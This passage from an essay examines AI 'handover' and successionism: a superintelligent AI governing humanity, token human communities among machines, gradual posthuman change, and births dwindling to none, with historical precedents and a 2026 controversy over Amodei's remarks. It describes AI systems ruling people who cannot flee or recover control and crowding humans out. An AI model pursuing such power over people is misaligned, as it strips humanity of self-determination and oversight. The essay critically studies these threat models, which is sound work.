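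The disanalogy argument depends on succession leaving no surviving population, which is plainly true only if births stop. In the table, "refusal" means people who object can stay out of the change, and "recovery" means people can undo it later.

| | Descent | Culture | Refusal | Recovery | Company for the last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past gentle endings | Yes, at least through relatives | In part | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
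| Handover | Yes | Yes | Contested | Contested | No last generation |
| Token communities | Yes, for a few families | In part | Contested | Contested | No last generation while they survive |
| Gradual change | Contested | Yes, with changes | Contested | Contested | Yes, altered descendants |
| Births dwindle to none | No | Contested | Only if nobody uses it | Not after the last fertile generation | Contested |

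### Living on under AI control

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a future where people live in comfort but a godlike AI decides where civilisation is going. She distinguishes this from successionism because the people who favour such a future want humanity to survive. Some of them sound resigned. A man who builds AI at a large company told her it was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and it was much better than everyone dying.

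If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, the blogger Scott Alexander would rather let it choose humanity's direction as well as its own. He asks why they shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and she can't see when most of humanity would agree to the arrangement.

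The idea became a public controversy in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and cited remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that seemed to agree. Amodei replied that day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He did not think society should give up self-determination even if central authority might make decisions more efficiently.

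*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but he had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The line between governing and doing tasks is hard to draw. In a 2024 essay, he had described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered this only as one possibility, though, and suggested that their criteria could come from human values. He has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His post didn't address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

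Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's disavowal consistent with all of his public statements that Mowshowitz knows of. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published her essay, so the figure is probably more an impression than a survey result.

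Amodei's wishes may matter less than whether he and his rivals can avoid a handover. Mowshowitz says that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, people could lose control even though hardly anyone in charge wanted that, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such systems at all, and that nobody has voted for them.

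The Shakers are a poor comparison for a handover of power to AI, because humanity would survive it. The Huguenots' position before they left France is closer. Henry IV granted them limited freedom of worship in 1598, and for most of a century they raised Protestant children under a Catholic crown. But the king could revoke their rights, and Louis XIV withdrew what was left of them in 1685. Some Huguenots were able to escape because other countries had different rulers. If one AI governed the whole world, people would have nowhere to flee, however kindly it had ruled at first. Several AI systems governing different places would be safer in this respect, as long as they let people move.

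Whether people could opt out of a benevolent AI's rule is contested, because they might be able to refuse its help but not its authority. It might let them farm, worship and marry as they pleased, and even do without AI in their daily lives, while still governing them. *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, imagines people willingly giving power to virtuous AI systems. Torres replies that its supporters haven't thought hard enough about the transition, because the vast majority of people do not want AI to run the world.

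Even if a well-designed AI would return control when asked, as supporters of a handover could say, people would still need to know how to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Manx survived the death of its last native speaker because learners had spent time with the old speakers while they were alive. After three generations of AI government, there might be excellent manuals on running a central bank but nobody alive who had seen a person run one.

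Even a handover that went well could leave people with a version of the problem Scheffler describes. Teslo finds no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another once AI did the work. The Crow survived as a people but seem to have lost their sense of purpose. However, they were coerced, so their case doesn't show that people living in comfort would feel the same way.

### A few communities among the machines

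Shiller offers his token communities as a reply to people who would preserve humanity for the sake of diversity, as they would preserve gorillas and giant pandas. He first argues that designers could create more variety with artificial creatures for the same resources, since human beings all have similar bodies and goals. But if a species does have value in itself, he thinks a token number of members would probably be enough to preserve it. A few small communities of people could then continue while artificial creatures received nearly everything else.

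Shiller also replies that a wish for more diversity may be an unfair reason to bring worse-off beings into existence, which is in tension with this reply. He thinks human lives are significantly worse than artificial lives could be, so every child born in a token community would seem to be an example. The parents would presumably answer that they had wanted a child, not more diversity, and that the child was glad to be alive. That is a good answer, but it would also apply to the billions of other children Shiller thinks it would be better not to have.

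Humanity would then be in the position of the Parsis in India or the Amish in North America, a small group inside a much larger population. We can still learn from the precedents, but mostly about how such groups fare while they last. The Huguenots were welcome in Prussia largely for their skills. The Amish buy their farmland and pay their hospital bills. Parsi women who married outsiders have been able to put their case to non-Parsi judges.

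A token community might have nothing useful to sell to the machines, could not emigrate, and could appeal only to AI judges. It would depend almost entirely on the machines' goodwill. Designers might manage to build that in, but the community could do little to enforce it. According to Mills, Elon Musk has long said that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Labradors generally live well because people are fond of them, but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed.

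Torres doubts that posthumans would keep ordinary people they had no use for, and the same worry applies to machine successors. The worry may be too hasty, since people spend a good deal of money on giant pandas, which are no use to them and live on land that could be farmed. However, Shiller mentions in a footnote a stronger thesis that he finds about as plausible as his own. On this thesis, people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, where suffering is so common, and devote the resources to artificial creatures. Successors who accepted it would not preserve pandas and might see no reason to preserve people.

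Refusal is contested because somebody would have to decide which families carried on, unless the communities were free to grow as the Amish have. A quota would stop most people who wanted descendants from having them, but Shiller says he isn't claiming anyone should be barred from having natural children.

Recovery depends on how small "token" is. In a community with N breeding adults who pair off at random, chance removes about 1/(2N) of the remaining genetic variety in each generation. After t generations the share that remains is

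(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

Over forty generations, or a little over a thousand years, a community with 50 breeding adults would lose about a third of its genetic variety, while one with 500 would lose about 4 per cent. Communities that exchanged partners would lose less than isolated ones. Even a damaged population might grow back if its members were free to have large families, but an AI government that had deliberately kept the population small would have a reason to prevent this.

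The end of a token community would also be a much greater loss than the closing of a Shaker village. The Shakers' neighbours in Maine go on having children, but once the last token community was gone, there would be no human neighbours left, and the disanalogy argument would apply in full.

### Descendants who are no longer human

Nina Panickssery objects to replacing humans even with wiser and happier machines, but she accepts very gradual change. People could become something else over many generations if each generation descended from the previous one and had its approval, so that nobody was "replaced" at any particular moment. She compares this to the evolution of chimps into humans (strictly, the two share an ancestor). She contrasts it with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and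 take over the planet.

Sterilisation makes the contrast too easy, because it would injure the chimps however good the llamas were. Suppose instead that the chimps enjoyed the llamas' company and had fewer and fewer young. This represents Shiller's proposal more fairly. Nobody would have forced the chimps to do anything, but the llamas would not be descended from them. Panickssery would presumably still object, since her complaint is about losing her own kind. She also values each stage for itself, and says that her children would matter to her whether or not they could produce grandchildren. A successionist who told her that the llamas were a fine result would miss part of what she cares about.

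Assimilation is a fairly good precedent for gradual change. Berlin's Huguenots moved from French to German over several generations, and the refugees who arrived in the 1680s did not choose a German-speaking congregation. Small steps can add up to a change that nobody at the start would have accepted, even though each generation might be content with the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 95 per cent of what its parents cared about. About 36 per cent of the original concerns would remain after twenty generations, and about 5 per cent after sixty.

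So approving each step does not mean approving the whole. But the same is true of ordinary human history, and hardly anyone thinks we wronged medieval peasants by abandoning most of their beliefs. At each step, the people who raise the next generation can also slow down or stop if they dislike where things are going, whereas the chimps in the voluntary version lose that influence as the llamas take over.

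Many of the technologists who reject AI successionism want a much faster version of this future, through mind uploading or merging with machines. In October 2026 Torres contrasted the posthumans they hope for, who would be extensions of us, with separately built systems that displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres counts Amodei among these technologists because Amodei has written that uploads might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though Amodei added that they carry risks. So someone can reject a handover to AI and still be open to a world without *Homo sapiens*.

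Torres regards both camps as pro-extinctionist, and the species would be gone if every human were altered. But the camps differ in how far humanity would continue, which matters most for the disanalogy argument. The Neanderthals disappeared as a distinct population but left descendants, and altered humans would continue humanity much more closely than those descendants continued the Neanderthals.

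Descent is contested mainly because of uploading. A child with edited genes still has parents, but an upload might have a person's memories and personality without a body. If the scan destroyed the brain, a critic could say that the person had died and left a good copy. Panickssery thinks it might be fine for her family to live and evolve inside a fast simulation, provided that it had no errors and their lives were as real as ours. She is unsure whether she would edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. If even she would consider giving up a biological body, then people can prefer their own kind without requiring it to stay biological.

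The freedom to stay unaltered could shrink over time. Parents who left their children unaltered might find that schools taught at a pace set for altered children and that employers wanted only altered adults. Any families that still refused would become a small human population among more powerful successors, with all the difficulties of a token community. They would also be the best hope of recovery. If no such families remained, recovery would depend on whether altered people could reverse the changes and wanted to.

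The last unaltered people would at least have altered children and grandchildren. They might find these descendants hard to understand, as a French-speaking grandmother in Berlin might have found grandchildren who spoke only German. That would be a real loss, but they would still have families, as she did.

### When births dwindle to none

Shiller considers whether people could improve themselves instead of making way for machines, and argues that building new lives would most likely be better. Human bodies were not designed for easy repair. Character comes from complicated interactions between genes and surroundings, so removing one fault might create a larger one. Even perfected people would need food, space and possessions, and agriculture already takes up a large share of the Earth's surface.

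The second reason, about resources, is strong against people with edited genes but weak against uploads, which would not need food and might use no more land or energy than other artificial minds. Uploads would also have a history as human beings. They would bring human jealousy and cruelty, so Shiller could still prefer minds built from scratch, but his argument about resources doesn't by itself show that humanity's successors should have no human past.

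The disanalogy argument is strongest against this form of succession, in which births stop permanently. Shakers had nephews and nieces, Huguenots had grandchildren, and a token community would have at least some children. Here every human line ends, and any surviving population would consist entirely of machines. Whether culture continues then depends on whether the machines would take up human practices or only store the records. The last people would have company in the machines only if the machines could feel something for them.

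If everyone is free to refuse, births will fall to zero only if nobody uses that freedom. A successionist who promises that anyone may refuse should therefore expect to end up with something like Shiller's token communities, but without the limit on their size.

Supporters of a handover, by contrast, intend people to live on, but a population that no longer controls land, money or law can dwindle without anyone choosing it. To rely on the table's more favourable answers about descent and company, supporters would need to explain what would stop AI systems from crowding people out a century later, when the people who agreed to the handover were dead.

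The form of succession also limits which precedents a successionist can use. The Huguenots' descendants became German, and most of them would probably not have considered this a tragedy. Their contentment is some evidence that people can change a great deal and be glad of it, so it supports gradual change. It provides very little evidence about a future in which nobody has any descendants.
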